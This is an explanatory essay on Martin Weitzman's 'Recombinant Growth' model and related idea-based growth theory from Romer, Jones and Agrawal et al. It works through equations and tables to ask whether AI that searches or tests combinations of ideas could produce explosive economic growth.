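# Martin Weitzman's "Recombinant Growth" (1998) and the argument that AI could cause explosive economic growth

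## How economists explained growth through ideas before Weitzman

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that new ideas come from combining old ones, and that possible combinations multiply so fast that growth is limited by an economy's capacity to turn them into something usable. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) care about this argument because AI systems might search through those combinations or develop them, and so raise the limit.

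Weitzman (1942–2019) taught at Yale and MIT before moving to Harvard, and is best known for environmental economics. The Harvard Environmental Economics Program (HEEP), in its notice *Martin Weitzman (1942-2019)*, lists "Prices vs. Quantities", his article on how regulators should choose their instruments under uncertainty, among the field's most frequently cited. Weitzman (1995) first circulated the growth paper through the Harvard Institute of Economic Research, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in May 1998. By then economists had spent more than a decade rebuilding the theory of growth around ideas, and his paper starts from that theory.

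### Ideas, objects and increasing returns

The theory rests on a difference between ideas and objects, which Paul Romer illustrated with two writers in *Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development* (1993). One has a 1,000-page handwritten manuscript, no computer, and no experience of word processing. Helping her requires buying a computer and spending time teaching her to use it. The other has just deleted the only copy of his finished manuscript. A friend can give him a copy of file-recovery software in a few seconds, save him thousands of hours of work, and still have the software afterward. Romer grouped the first writer's missing skill with objects, like her missing computer, because a skill belongs to one person, who can do only one job at a time.

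Economists call a good like the software nonrival: one person's use of it leaves just as much for everybody else. A simple production function shows why this matters for growth:

Y = A·F(K, L)

Here Y is output, A is the stock of ideas, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labor. In *Growth and Ideas*, the economist Charles Jones (2004) sets out the usual reasoning about F, known as the replication argument. A company can double its output of computer chips by building a second, identical factory and staffing it with identical workers. Doubling K and L therefore doubles output. The company does not have to invent the chip again, because both factories can use the same design.

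If A is 1 and the machines and workers together make F(K, L) equal to 100, output is 100. Doubling the machines and workers raises output to 200, and doubling the stock of ideas as well raises it to 400. Economists say that a process has increasing returns to a set of inputs when doubling all of them more than doubles output, as it does here.

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gave a less tidy example, in which extra research brings a less than proportional improvement. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer mistakenly wrote "trillion", but this doesn't affect the ratios.) A second factory with another 100 workers brings the total to 4 million. If the firm had instead spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have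 had a 30-megabyte drive, and two factories would have made 6 million megabytes. Doubling all the inputs would therefore have tripled output, even though doubling the engineering time raised the drive's capacity by only half.

Increasing returns help explain why economists were slow to build ideas into their models. In a perfectly competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. Given constant returns to machines and labor, those payments use up everything the firm produces, leaving nothing to pay whoever had the idea. In Romer's model, patents solve this problem by letting a firm that owns a design charge more than its cost of production, and the profit repays the research.

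Nonrivalry also explains why ideas can raise income per person indefinitely while machines cannot. Machines are an accumulable input, which means an economy can add more of them by reinvesting part of its output. But reinvestment alone cannot sustain growth in income per person, because each additional machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same, as Robert Solow showed in the 1950s. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, contrasts an additional computer, which makes one worker more productive, with the code for the first spreadsheet, which made any number of workers more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person.

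### The idea production function

If ideas drive growth, a theory of growth needs some account of how fast they arrive. Economists give it as an idea production function, an equation that says how many new ideas a given research effort and a given stock of ideas yield. In Romer's 1990 model it reads:

dA/dt = δ·H·A

The left side is the number of new ideas per unit of time, H is the amount of human capital (roughly, educated labor) at work in research, and δ is a constant that measures how productive research is. An idea in this model is a design for a new capital good, so A is the number of designs. A appears on the right side because Romer assumed that every researcher can learn from everything discovered so far. A rival who is barred from making a patented widget can still read the patent and learn something useful for a different product. On this view, an engineer today discovers more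 than one with the same schooling a century ago because there is more to build on.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the stock of ideas, δ·H. If this rate is 2% a year, the same research staff will find 20 new ideas in a year when the stock is 1,000, and 20,000 when the stock is a million. The stock keeps growing at 2% a year even if the number of researchers never increases.

Romer acknowledged that his results depend heavily on A entering the equation in exact proportion. He wrote that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model." If knowledge raised the productivity of research less than proportionally, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He kept the proportional form partly because it made the algebra tractable, and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running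 out.

The equation makes a prediction that economists can check: twice as many researchers should mean twice the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts it. The resources going into research had risen steeply while productivity growth had stayed roughly level. Jones kept most of Romer's structure and loosened the idea production function, whose general form is:

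dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

L now stands for researchers alone. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. At a lower value, the flow less than doubles because some researchers are working on the same discovery.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect present research. Old ideas give researchers better tools, which raises φ, but researchers may make the easiest discoveries first, which lowers it. When the stock of ideas doubles, each researcher's yield doubles if φ = 1, rises by about 41% if φ = 0.5, stays the same if φ = 0, and halves if φ = −1. Whenever φ is below 1, each researcher's yield fails to keep pace with the stock of ideas, but it falls only if φ is negative.

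Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ·L^λ/A^(1−φ). At φ = 1, the denominator equals 1, and a fixed number of researchers sustains a fixed rate of growth forever, as in Romer's model. At any value below 1, the denominator grows as ideas accumulate. With φ = 0.5 and a fixed number of researchers, growth that starts at 2% a year falls to 1% once the stock of ideas has quadrupled. Researchers keep finding new ideas and people keep getting richer, but the growth rate falls toward zero.

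The growth rate of ideas can hold steady only if the number of researchers keeps growing, so that the numerator rises along with the denominator. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the two rise at the same pace when the stock of ideas grows at λn/(1−φ). With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and n = 1%, ideas grow by 2% a year. In the long run the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, so Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth. Moving a larger share of the workforce into research makes an economy richer than it would otherwise have been, but does not change its long-run growth rate. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model because growth comes from research inside the model, while its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

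Later evidence has favored φ < 1. Jones reports estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, including Jones himself, that translate to a φ of roughly 0.75 for semiconductors, 0 for firm-level data and −2 for the economy as a whole. These estimates are good evidence against Romer's value of 1, but they vary too widely to be good evidence for any particular alternative. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and λ = 1, the long-run growth rate of ideas would be 4% a year using the semiconductor estimate and a third of one percent using the economy-wide estimate.

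Jones has a second, more theoretical objection to φ = 1. A model with that assumption produces steady growth even if knowledge is a rival good, like a machine, so growth doesn't depend on nonrivalry, the property Romer considered fundamental. With φ < 1, nonrivalry is essential. More people produce more ideas, but this raises income per person only because everyone can use every idea.

### Exponential, super-exponential and explosive growth

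Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, whatever the rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows by 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years. Over 25 years, the economy growing at 3% becomes about twice as large, and the one growing at 30% becomes about 700 times as large.

Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In Romer's equation, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so growth is super-exponential whenever that number is increasing. Jones describes growth rates in that case as exploding over time. If φ were greater than 1, growth would be super-exponential even with a fixed number of researchers.

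In the debate about AI, "explosive growth" has the narrower meaning of world output growing by more than 30% a year. Steady growth of 35% a year would count as explosive, though it is only exponential. If the growth rate rose from 1% to 2% over a century, growth would be super-exponential but still far below the threshold. Forecasts of 30% growth draw on the equations above but change the research input. In Romer's and Jones's models that input is human, and it can't be increased by investing spare output. If machines could do research, the L in Jones's equation would become an input that can be accumulated through investment.

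### What the equations left out

Romer and Jones disagreed about the value of φ, but in both models the economist supplies it. Neither equation describes how researchers use old ideas to get new ones, so neither can explain why a stock of 1,000 ideas should yield 20 more in a year, or why the yield should follow the same rule when the stock reaches a million. Jones acknowledges this when he compares ideas to diamonds in a mine. Rich veins may alternate with poor ones, and he sees no obvious reason why the difficulty of finding the next idea should change in the regular way that steady growth requires. Weitzman aimed to derive the equation from an account of how old ideas give rise to new ones, which he called "microfoundations for the knowledge production function" in his abstract.

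Weitzman's explanation of new ideas as combinations of existing ones had a long history. *Recombinant Growth* cites *Theory of Economic Development* by the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who early in the twentieth century described innovation as carrying out "new combinations." He meant mainly that entrepreneurs put existing materials and productive forces to new uses, in new products, production methods or ways of organizing an industry. He did not count how many such combinations were possible.

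In 1993 Romer remarked that the ingredients of a child's chemistry set allow more distinct mixtures than there are atoms in the universe, as Jones reports in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021). If each ingredient can only be in or out of a mixture, N ingredients allow 2^N mixtures, so each added ingredient doubles the total. Twenty ingredients allow about a million mixtures, and 266 allow more than 10^80, the usual estimate of the number of atoms. Amounts also matter in chemistry, and with a hundred possible quantities of each ingredient, about 40 ingredients are enough.

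Romer gave a more practical example in the Econlib edition of his encyclopedia entry on economic growth. "Possibilities do not add up. They multiply," he wrote. The periodic table has about a hundred elements, so there are some 94 million ways to pick four of them in order. Allowing about 3,500 sets of proportions for each choice gives 330 billion recipes. Laboratories that evaluated a thousand recipes a day would need nearly a million years to get through them, according to Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*. The total excludes mixtures of five or more elements and differences in temperature and pressure.

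Such calculations show that the world will not soon run out of things to try, but not how many of those things are worth having. According to Jones's 2004 chapter, when Romer presented calculations like these at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof asked how many of the combinations were like chicken ice cream. Finding out requires making and testing each combination, and the million years in Romer's example is the time laboratories would spend doing so. Neither Romer's 1990 equation nor Jones's revision includes the number of untried combinations or the cost of trying one. Weitzman added both to the idea production function.

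## Weitzman's model: combining ideas and paying to develop them

Weitzman modeled the production of ideas on an agricultural research station, which breeds new plants by cross-pollinating the varieties it already has. A station with 20 varieties can make 190 different crosses. Any cross that turns out well becomes a new variety, which breeders can then cross with the others. Making a cross is easy, but the breeders then have to grow the offspring and compare them with existing varieties, which takes land, labor and several seasons.

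Weitzman's industrial example was Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, according to Matt Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay from a newsletter on innovation research. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus before he found one that worked. Clancy adds that inventors could then use the bulb in desk lamps, spotlights and headlights. This story may be too simple. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison’s Light* contrasts it with another popular picture, in which Edison planned a complete lighting system and left the technical details to a skilled staff. The model requires only that trying things out costs money, which was true in either case. Edison also couldn't try every combination. He wanted a tungsten filament, Nautilus (2026) reports, but nobody could yet make one, and he ended up testing carbonized plant material.

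A candidate combination, or candidate, is a pair of ideas that nobody has tried combining yet. An economy's processing capacity is the resources it has for developing and testing candidates. Weitzman first makes his argument without processing capacity, then adds it.

### Growth when testing costs nothing

A stock of A ideas contains A(A−1)/2 pairs, because each idea can go with A−1 others and this counts every pair twice. In the first round all of them are candidates. After that, the only untried pairs are those that include at least one idea from the latest batch. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, writes the number of candidates H as:

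H(t) = C(A(t)) − C(A(t−1))

Here C(A) is the number of pairs, A(A−1)/2. If a fixed share p of the candidates succeeds, the stock gains p·H(t) new ideas.

Clancy starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs produce a new idea. The 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs, which produce 49 new ideas, rounded down. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs. Researchers have already tried 4,950 of them, which leaves 6,076. Of these, 4,900 combine a new idea with an old one and 1,176 combine two new ones. The 6,076 untried pairs produce about 61 more ideas.

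A little algebra shows where this leads. Dividing the size of one batch of new ideas by the size of the batch before it gives:

p·[A(t) + A(t−1) − 1]/2

This is roughly the success share times the average of the last two stocks. In Clancy's second round it equals 0.01 × 124, or 1.24, so the second batch is 24% larger than the first. The stock never shrinks, so the ratio keeps rising. After a few more rounds, the latest batch is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, and a round that starts with a stock of A ends with about p·A²/2. Each round then multiplies the stock by about p·A/2, and because this multiple rises without limit as A grows, growth is super-exponential.

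The explosion happens only if the ratio rises above 1. If only 0.4% of candidates succeeded, Clancy's second batch would be less than half the size of the first, and the stock would level off at fewer than 140 ideas. An economy needs either enough ideas to begin with or a high enough success share for the batches to keep growing.

Weitzman remarked in passing that a long period of slow growth followed by an explosion fits the history of innovation quite well. Clancy describes a 2019 working paper by Roger Koppl and colleagues that develops this idea with a model in which people combine the objects around them at random and keep whatever proves useful. Growth in the model is slow for a long time and then very fast, and Koppl and colleagues argue that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere. But income per person has grown at a very steady rate for the past hundred years, which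 a model where testing ideas is free cannot explain.

### What changes when testing costs money

Suppose an economy spends an amount J on research and development (R&D) and spreads it evenly over H candidates, so that each receives J/H. Weitzman made the probability of success, π, depend on this amount. The number of new ideas is then:

ΔA = H·π(J/H)

*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) sets out the conditions on π. A candidate that receives no money never succeeds. More money improves its chances, but with diminishing returns, and the probability can't exceed 1. The formula has constant returns to scale because doubling both the budget and the number of candidates leaves spending per candidate unchanged, so the number of new ideas doubles.

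An invented example shows what happens when the number of candidates rises but the budget stays fixed. Suppose a candidate that receives x million dollars has a 1% × x/(1+x) chance of success. With $1 million the chance is 0.5%, and no amount of money raises it above 1%. If a budget of $1 billion is split evenly among 1,000 candidates, about 5 succeed. The same budget yields about 9.1 successes with 10,000 candidates and 9.9 with 100,000, and it can never yield more than 10. Doubling the budget for 100,000 candidates, however, raises the number of successes from 9.9 to 19.6.

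The reason is that the first dollar spent on a candidate does more good than later ones. When candidates are scarce, researchers have to keep spending on the same few. When there are more, they can spread the budget so thinly that nearly every dollar is a first dollar, and a first dollar buys a probability of success equal to π′(0), the slope of π at zero. At that point additional candidates have nothing left to improve. The number of new ideas approaches:

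ΔA = π′(0)·J

H, the number of untried combinations, has dropped out, but spending and what each dollar achieves still matter. Tsur and Zemel express the same result as a cost. The expected cost of a new idea falls as the number of candidates grows, but never below 1/π′(0), which is $100 million in the example above.

In any economy that keeps growing, the number of candidate ideas eventually grows faster than the budget for developing them. If the stock of ideas grows by 2% a year, the number of new pairs, each a candidate for development, grows by about 4%. In Weitzman's model, output can't outgrow ideas in the long run, so a budget that is a fixed share of output also grows by 2%, and spending per candidate falls by about 2% a year. If researchers combined three ideas at a time, candidates would grow by about 6% a year and spending per candidate would fall faster.

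### The long-run growth rate

To get from ideas to economic growth, the model needs a production function. Tsur and Zemel use:

Y = F(K, A·L)

As before, Y is output, K is capital and L is labor. Ideas multiply labor, so doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. F has constant returns to K and A·L, so with a fixed workforce, doubling both capital and ideas doubles output. The economy then has twice as much to invest in both, which is just enough to keep them growing at the same percentage rate.

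Weitzman treated the shares of output that go to investment as fixed. Call the R&D share s and the share that goes to new machines s_K. In the long run machines, ideas and output all grow at the same rate g. If machines never wear out, the additions to the two stocks each year are:

g·K = s_K·Y

g·A = π′(0)·s·Y

Solving these for K and A and substituting them into the production function gives the growth rate:

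g = F(s_K, π′(0)·s·L)

Everything on the right is constant, so growth is exponential. For example, if F = √(K·A·L), L = 1 and π′(0) = 0.1, an economy that puts 20% of its output into machines and 2% into R&D grows by 2% a year. Doubling the R&D share raises growth to 2.8%, and doubling both shares raises it to 4%.

In the long run, the number of new ideas is proportional to the existing stock, as in Romer's equation. Weitzman's explanation is that more ideas increase output, which pays for more development. But exact proportionality still depends on an assumption, now about the returns to scale in F rather than the idea production function. The formula also implies that a country with more workers should grow faster, and Jones had already criticized Romer's model for a similar prediction.

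Tsur and Zemel replaced the fixed shares with those that serve consumers best over time. They found that the best R&D share settles at a constant, as Weitzman had assumed, but that growth is not guaranteed. Growth continues only if developing ideas is cheap enough for the long-run return on capital to exceed the rate at which consumers discount the future. The economy may also need to start with a minimum amount of capital to avoid eventual stagnation. Privileggi and Ramello (2008), in *IPRs, Knowledge Production, and Endogenous Growth*, gave all R&D to a single monopolist. This made each new idea more expensive, but an economy that kept growing still approached the same long-run path.

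### A worked example

Clancy assumes each test costs $1 million. US output was $21 trillion in 2020, so an economy that size could run at most 21 million tests a year, even if it spent all its output on R&D. The table shows his example year by year, with one round each year. It rounds the first batch of ideas down to 49 and later batches to the nearest whole number.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Candidates | New ideas if all are tested | Growth in the stock | Cost of testing all |
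|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 | 41% | $6 billion |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 | 52% | $11 billion |
| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 | 90% | $29 billion |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 | 219% | $133 billion |
| 6 | 1,939 | about 1.7 million | 16,950 | 874% | $1.7 trillion |
| 7 | 18,889 | about 177 million | about 1.8 million | about 9,300% | $177 trillion |

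(Clancy's own figures for the last two rounds are 1.6 million and 153 million candidates, because he rounds down every time.)

The country can afford to test everything in the first six rounds, and even the sixth takes only 8% of its output. Testing everything in the seventh would take more than eight times its output. If the country spent all its output on tests, it could run 21 million, about 12% of the total, and would get 210,000 new ideas instead of 1.8 million. A country that spent 3% of its output on R&D could run only 630,000 tests a year and would fall short one round earlier, in the sixth.

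With the same budget, the eighth round would bring another 210,000 ideas, and the percentage growth rate would fall. The rate can stay constant only if the new ideas raise output, which pays for more tests. Clancy compares this to an animal population with plenty of food, which grows at a constant rate because each animal has a fixed number of offspring.

If tests become a thousand times cheaper, at $1,000 each, the country can run 21 billion of them, and the seventh round costs less than 1% of its output. But the 1.8 million ideas from that round form about 1.6 trillion new pairs, 76 times as many as the country can test, so the thousandfold fall in cost adds only one round in which it can test every pair. For the country to test every pair through the ninth round, tests would have to be about six trillion times cheaper than they were at $1 million.

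Cheaper tests raise growth much more after the limit binds. If the whole cost of developing an idea falls by a factor of a thousand, π′(0) rises by the same factor. In the square-root example above, long-run growth then rises from 2% to 63% a year, well over the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The result depends heavily on how much ideas contribute to output. The square root gives machines and ideas equal weight. If ideas had a weight of one-third, growth would rise only to 20%, and with a weight of two-thirds it would rise to 200%. In every case growth settles at the new rate, which would keep rising only if costs kept falling.

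### If development gets harder or easier

Weitzman also considered what happens if ideas become harder or easier to combine as they accumulate. In Clancy's summary, growth can stop, stay steady or become infinite.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose that output is proportional to the stock of ideas, which is growing by 2% a year. If the cost of developing an idea never changes, growth stays at 2%. If the cost doubles whenever the stock doubles, a budget twice as large buys only as many ideas as before. Growth then falls to 1% after the first doubling and 0.5% after the second, and keeps falling toward zero. In Weitzman's own version, growth can halt if combining ideas gets progressively harder and ideas are important enough to progress. The second condition presumably matters because an economy that could substitute machines for ideas might keep growing by building machines.

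If the cost instead halves whenever the stock doubles, the growth rate doubles each time. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that just over 6. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, at which point the stock of ideas is infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real economy could reach that point, but growth would become extremely fast well before then.

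The model doesn't determine which of these cases applies, because that depends on how development costs change. The evidence so far points to rising costs. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, cite Bloom and colleagues, the economists who estimated φ, as evidence that research productivity has been falling. That evidence comes from research done mostly by people, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen if research were done differently.

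### Two criticisms

Jones objects that combinatorics plays "essentially no formal role" in determining Weitzman's growth rate, which he finds disappointing and puzzling. The formula supports his objection, since it has no term for the number of pairs and would be the same if researchers combined ideas ten at a time. Any other source of candidates that outgrew the R&D budget would lead to the same long-run rate, so steady growth is not evidence that new ideas come from combining old ones. Combination does give a reason to expect more candidates than anyone can test, and it offers an explanation for why growth accelerates before the R&D budget becomes the limit. Agrawal and colleagues regret that growth theorists have made little use of the model. Jones later built a model in which the number of combinations does affect growth.

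The other criticism is that the model assumes a constant proportion of combinations is worth having, which Clancy calls a "buried assumption". In the first step of the argument, this proportion is the fixed p. In the second, the probability of success depends only on the money spent on each candidate, so with equal spending, a candidate drawn from a stock of a million ideas is as likely to succeed as one from a stock of a hundred. Growth stays steady in Weitzman's model only if this holds indefinitely. If the share of good candidates halved whenever the stock doubled, the cost of each success would double each time, and growth would fade as it does when development gets harder. Clancy thinks the share could fall because later ideas are built from many earlier ones and may be harder to combine, or rise because inventions such as AI may help researchers pick out the good combinations.

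Jones cites work by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, who found that new combinations of existing technologies accounted for half of US patents in the 1800s and more than three-quarters in recent decades, and that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. This is good evidence that inventors work largely by recombining what exists. But we can't use it to tell whether the success share has been constant, because patent records leave out most of the combinations that failed.

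## AI as a tool for searching and testing combinations of ideas

If most combinations of ideas fail, a tool that predicts which ones will work could save researchers much of the cost of trying them. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of Atomwise, a company whose AI system predicts which molecules might make safe and effective drugs, so that chemists can test the most promising ones first. Economists have built several models of how such tools would affect growth, and the results depend mostly on what they assume about the cost of examining a combination.

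### Combinations in Jones's equation

In Agrawal and colleagues' model, each researcher has access to A^φ of the A existing ideas, where φ lies between 0 and 1. If φ = 0.5, a researcher can draw on 10 ideas out of 100 but only 20 out of 400, so the accessible share shrinks as knowledge grows. Weitzman combined ideas in pairs, but researchers in this model can combine any number at once, so 10 ideas allow 2^10, or 1,024, combinations.

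A separate parameter, θ (theta), measures how well researchers can search those combinations. The idea production function is:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·(2^(θ·A^φ) − 1)/θ

As in Jones's equation, L is the number of researchers, λ accounts for duplicated effort and δ measures research productivity. At θ = 1, discoveries rise almost in proportion to the number of combinations. At lower values they rise more slowly, and as θ approaches zero the equation turns into:

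dA/dt = ln(2)·δ·L^λ·A^φ

This is Jones's equation apart from the constant ln(2), but φ here covers only access to knowledge. In Jones's version, it covers all the effects of past discoveries on present research.

When θ = 0, the search is like that of an inventor who starts from a working combination and changes one element at a time. Ten ideas allow ten such changes and twenty allow twenty, so the search expands only as fast as the inventor's knowledge. AI raises θ if it lets the inventor explore combinations less similar to the starting one.

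AI could also change the other parameters. Better tools for finding relevant papers would raise φ, which would raise the long-run growth rate, λn/(1−φ). If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year and λ = 1, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%. Raising δ speeds up growth for a while but leaves the long-run rate unchanged.

A higher θ can raise growth much more. The table shows growth for a single researcher with δ = 1 and φ = 0.5, where growth is the number of discoveries in one period divided by the stock of ideas.

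| Stock of ideas | Ideas the researcher can use | Combinations | Discoveries if θ = 0 | Growth | Discoveries if θ = 0.1 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 6.9% | 10 | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 | 3.5% | 30 | 7.5% |
| 1,600 | 40 | about 1 trillion | 27.7 | 1.7% | 150 | 9.4% |
| 6,400 | 80 | about 10^24 | 55.5 | 0.9% | 2,550 | 40% |
| 25,600 | 160 | about 10^48 | 111 | 0.4% | 655,350 | 2,560% |

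With θ = 0, growth fades unless the number of researchers rises, but with θ = 0.1 it dips and then explodes. A long slowdown could therefore come before an explosion, so the recent fall in research productivity doesn't rule one out.

The table also shows why teams matter in this model. If θ = 0.1, two researchers who each know 10 ideas, with no overlap, will make a total of 20 discoveries if they work separately and 30 if they pool their knowledge. If θ = 0, they will make 13.9 either way.

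### Whether AI can keep up with the combinations

Any fixed value of θ above zero eventually makes the growth rate rise without limit. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that θ falls toward zero as ideas accumulate, because the growing number of combinations eventually exceeds what any search technology can handle. Under this assumption, a new AI system raises growth for a time, possibly a long time, before the economy returns to its old long-run growth rate.

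They assume this rather than derive it, partly because unbounded growth would break both the model and the normal workings of any real economy. Jones describes the assumption simply as a way to prevent explosive growth. The model therefore can't show whether AI will fall behind.

A falling θ keeps growth bounded only if it falls about as fast as each researcher's accessible knowledge rises. Suppose θ starts at 0.1 in the first row of the table and halves in each later row, as the number of usable ideas doubles. Discoveries in successive rows are then 10, 20, 40 and so on, and growth fades. If θ falls by only about 30% per row, growth drops to a little over 2% when the stock reaches 25,600 ideas, then rises forever, even though θ still goes to zero.

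Agrawal and colleagues end by discussing an "economic singularity", a point after which growth accelerates sharply. They think that if one ever came, it would probably come from a change in how the economy produces knowledge across many fields, not just information technology. They are more cautious in a later chapter in *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026), where they remark that "it is trivial to produce explosive growth rates in models of combinatorial search" and limit their analysis to steady growth. They would call a rise in growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational, though 4% is far below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

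### Growth when only the best idea counts

Jones derives steady growth differently in his "Recipes" paper. He treats each combination as a recipe whose productivity is a random draw, and assumes that people use only the best recipe found so far. In his model, most recipes are mediocre, and better ones are exponentially rarer.

The simplest case is an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds x is e^(−x). After K recipes, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K, just as the chance of a record temperature shrinks with the number of days already on file. If Z is the productivity of the best recipe so far, then:

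e^(−Z) ≈ 1/K, so Z ≈ ln K

The best of a thousand recipes has a productivity of about 6.9, the best of a million about 13.8, and the best of a billion about 20.7. Each thousandfold increase in the number of recipes adds about 6.9. If the number of recipes grew only exponentially, productivity would rise by a fixed amount each year, and its percentage growth would fall toward zero.

But N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Substituting this for K gives:

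Z ≈ ln(2^N) = N·ln 2

The logarithm cancels the power of two, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, productivity does too. In Jones's model, the number of ingredients grows because the number of researchers grows, so long-run growth still depends on population. The result holds for other thin-tailed distributions, where very good draws are very rare, though the growth rate may differ.

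This is the role for combinatorics that Jones found missing in Weitzman. It also lets him drop the economist Samuel Kortum's assumption that spectacularly good ideas are fairly common, which Kortum's 1997 model requires to get exponential growth from an exponentially growing number of draws. In Kortum's model, the same number of valuable new ideas each year is enough for steady growth, but in Jones's the number has to keep rising because each improvement is small. Jones finds that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favors his model, although people's reasons for patenting and publishing may also have changed.

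In the model, researchers must learn the productivity of all 2^N recipes. Going from 40 ingredients to 41 adds about 1.1 trillion recipes, and going from 50 to 51 adds about 1,100 trillion. Even at a dollar per recipe, no economy could pay for this for long. The initial evaluation of each recipe must therefore cost almost nothing, whereas in Weitzman's model a candidate that receives no money never succeeds.

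If each recipe had a fixed cost and the research budget grew by 4% a year, the number of recipes examined would eventually grow by 4% a year too. Productivity would then rise by only 0.04 a year. At a productivity level of 20, that is a growth rate of 0.2%, and the rate would keep falling.

Real research probably lies somewhere between these cases. People can reject chicken ice cream without making it, and experienced scientists dismiss most combinations without thinking about them at all. AI's effect on growth depends on how many combinations it can rule out without testing, and how much testing remains afterward.

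### The limits of better sorting

Weitzman's formula suggests that AI could make new ideas cheaper by choosing better candidates to test, but only down to the cost of a single test. This is an inference from his model, and neither he nor the later authors derived it. Suppose a test costs $1 million and one candidate in a hundred succeeds, as in Clancy's example, so each success costs $100 million on average. If an AI system picks candidates that succeed one time in ten, the cost falls to $10 million and the same budget produces ten times as many ideas. Even if every test succeeded, each idea would still cost $1 million.

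Sorting combinations of ideas before testing them can therefore raise the yield at most a hundredfold. After that, the economy needs cheaper tests or a larger testing budget. The limit disappears only if people trust AI's predictions enough to skip the tests.

A similar limit applies in *AI in Science*. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: finding a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something specific to test, and testing it. They calculate scientific productivity by multiplying together the productivity of each stage. Their main example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. A generative AI model can propose likely molecules directly, so the team doesn't have to rank every possible one. If the probability that a proposal works rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, the expected number of tests falls from a thousand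 to ten. This probability can't exceed one, so any gains beyond that point must come from the other stages.

AI has helped most with design so far. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says a problem is suitable for AI if it has too many combinations to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train on. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a useful result. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to screen porous materials that might capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned whether the selected materials would bind it well enough, and one wished the team "had computed a bit less and thought a bit more." A member of the team replied that they had wanted to try out methods, not to identify materials conclusively.

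Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to stay scarce where data are limited or goals conflict. People may have to decide which anomaly is worth explaining, guess at a cause nobody has proposed, or weigh a drug's effectiveness against its safety. In one study they describe, an algorithm altered defendants' mug shots to make release before trial more likely. People then had to compare the original and altered pictures to turn the pattern the algorithm had found into a hypothesis, which was that defendants with better-groomed and fuller faces are more likely to be released.

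It is less clear how long this scarcity will last. In the September 2025 draft they "argue for" the continuing importance of human judgment, and in the March 2026 revision they "assume" it, over a horizon of about ten years. Their own evidence shows how quickly AI's limits can change. They use ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, to illustrate the kind of reasoning that is hard for AI. Leading models scored no more than about 9% in early 2024, and by the end of that year a system from OpenAI had scored 87.5%. On a harder version released in 2025, AI scores rose from the low single digits to 54.2% by January 2026, compared with 60% for an individual person.

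### Near and distant combinations

AI may also change which combinations people try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how distant the ideas they combine are. Combining ideas from distant fields is less likely to work than combining ideas from neighboring ones, but it brings a larger advance when it succeeds. It may also open a new field, as when researchers created econophysics by applying methods from physics to financial markets. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovator displaces it.

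In the revised version of the paper, AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, which encourages firms to try them. But a distant combination opens up more opportunities for rivals, and because AI also makes research cheaper, more rivals enter to take them. The firm then has less time to profit from its breakthrough. Beyond some level of automation, the threat from rivals can outweigh the benefit of easier distant combinations, and firms return to nearby ones.

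In the main simulation, firms aim for the most distant discoveries when AI does about 80% of research tasks. Beyond that point they aim for nearer ones, but the growth of knowledge keeps speeding up because discoveries become more frequent. In another simulation, distant discoveries bring larger gains but create more openings for rivals, and crowding slows researchers less. Firms then start aiming nearer at about 25%, and growth starts to fall once AI does about 70% of the tasks. These percentages depend too heavily on the simulation settings to serve as forecasts. More automation makes firms aim nearer only if distant discoveries are assumed to create more opportunities than nearby ones.

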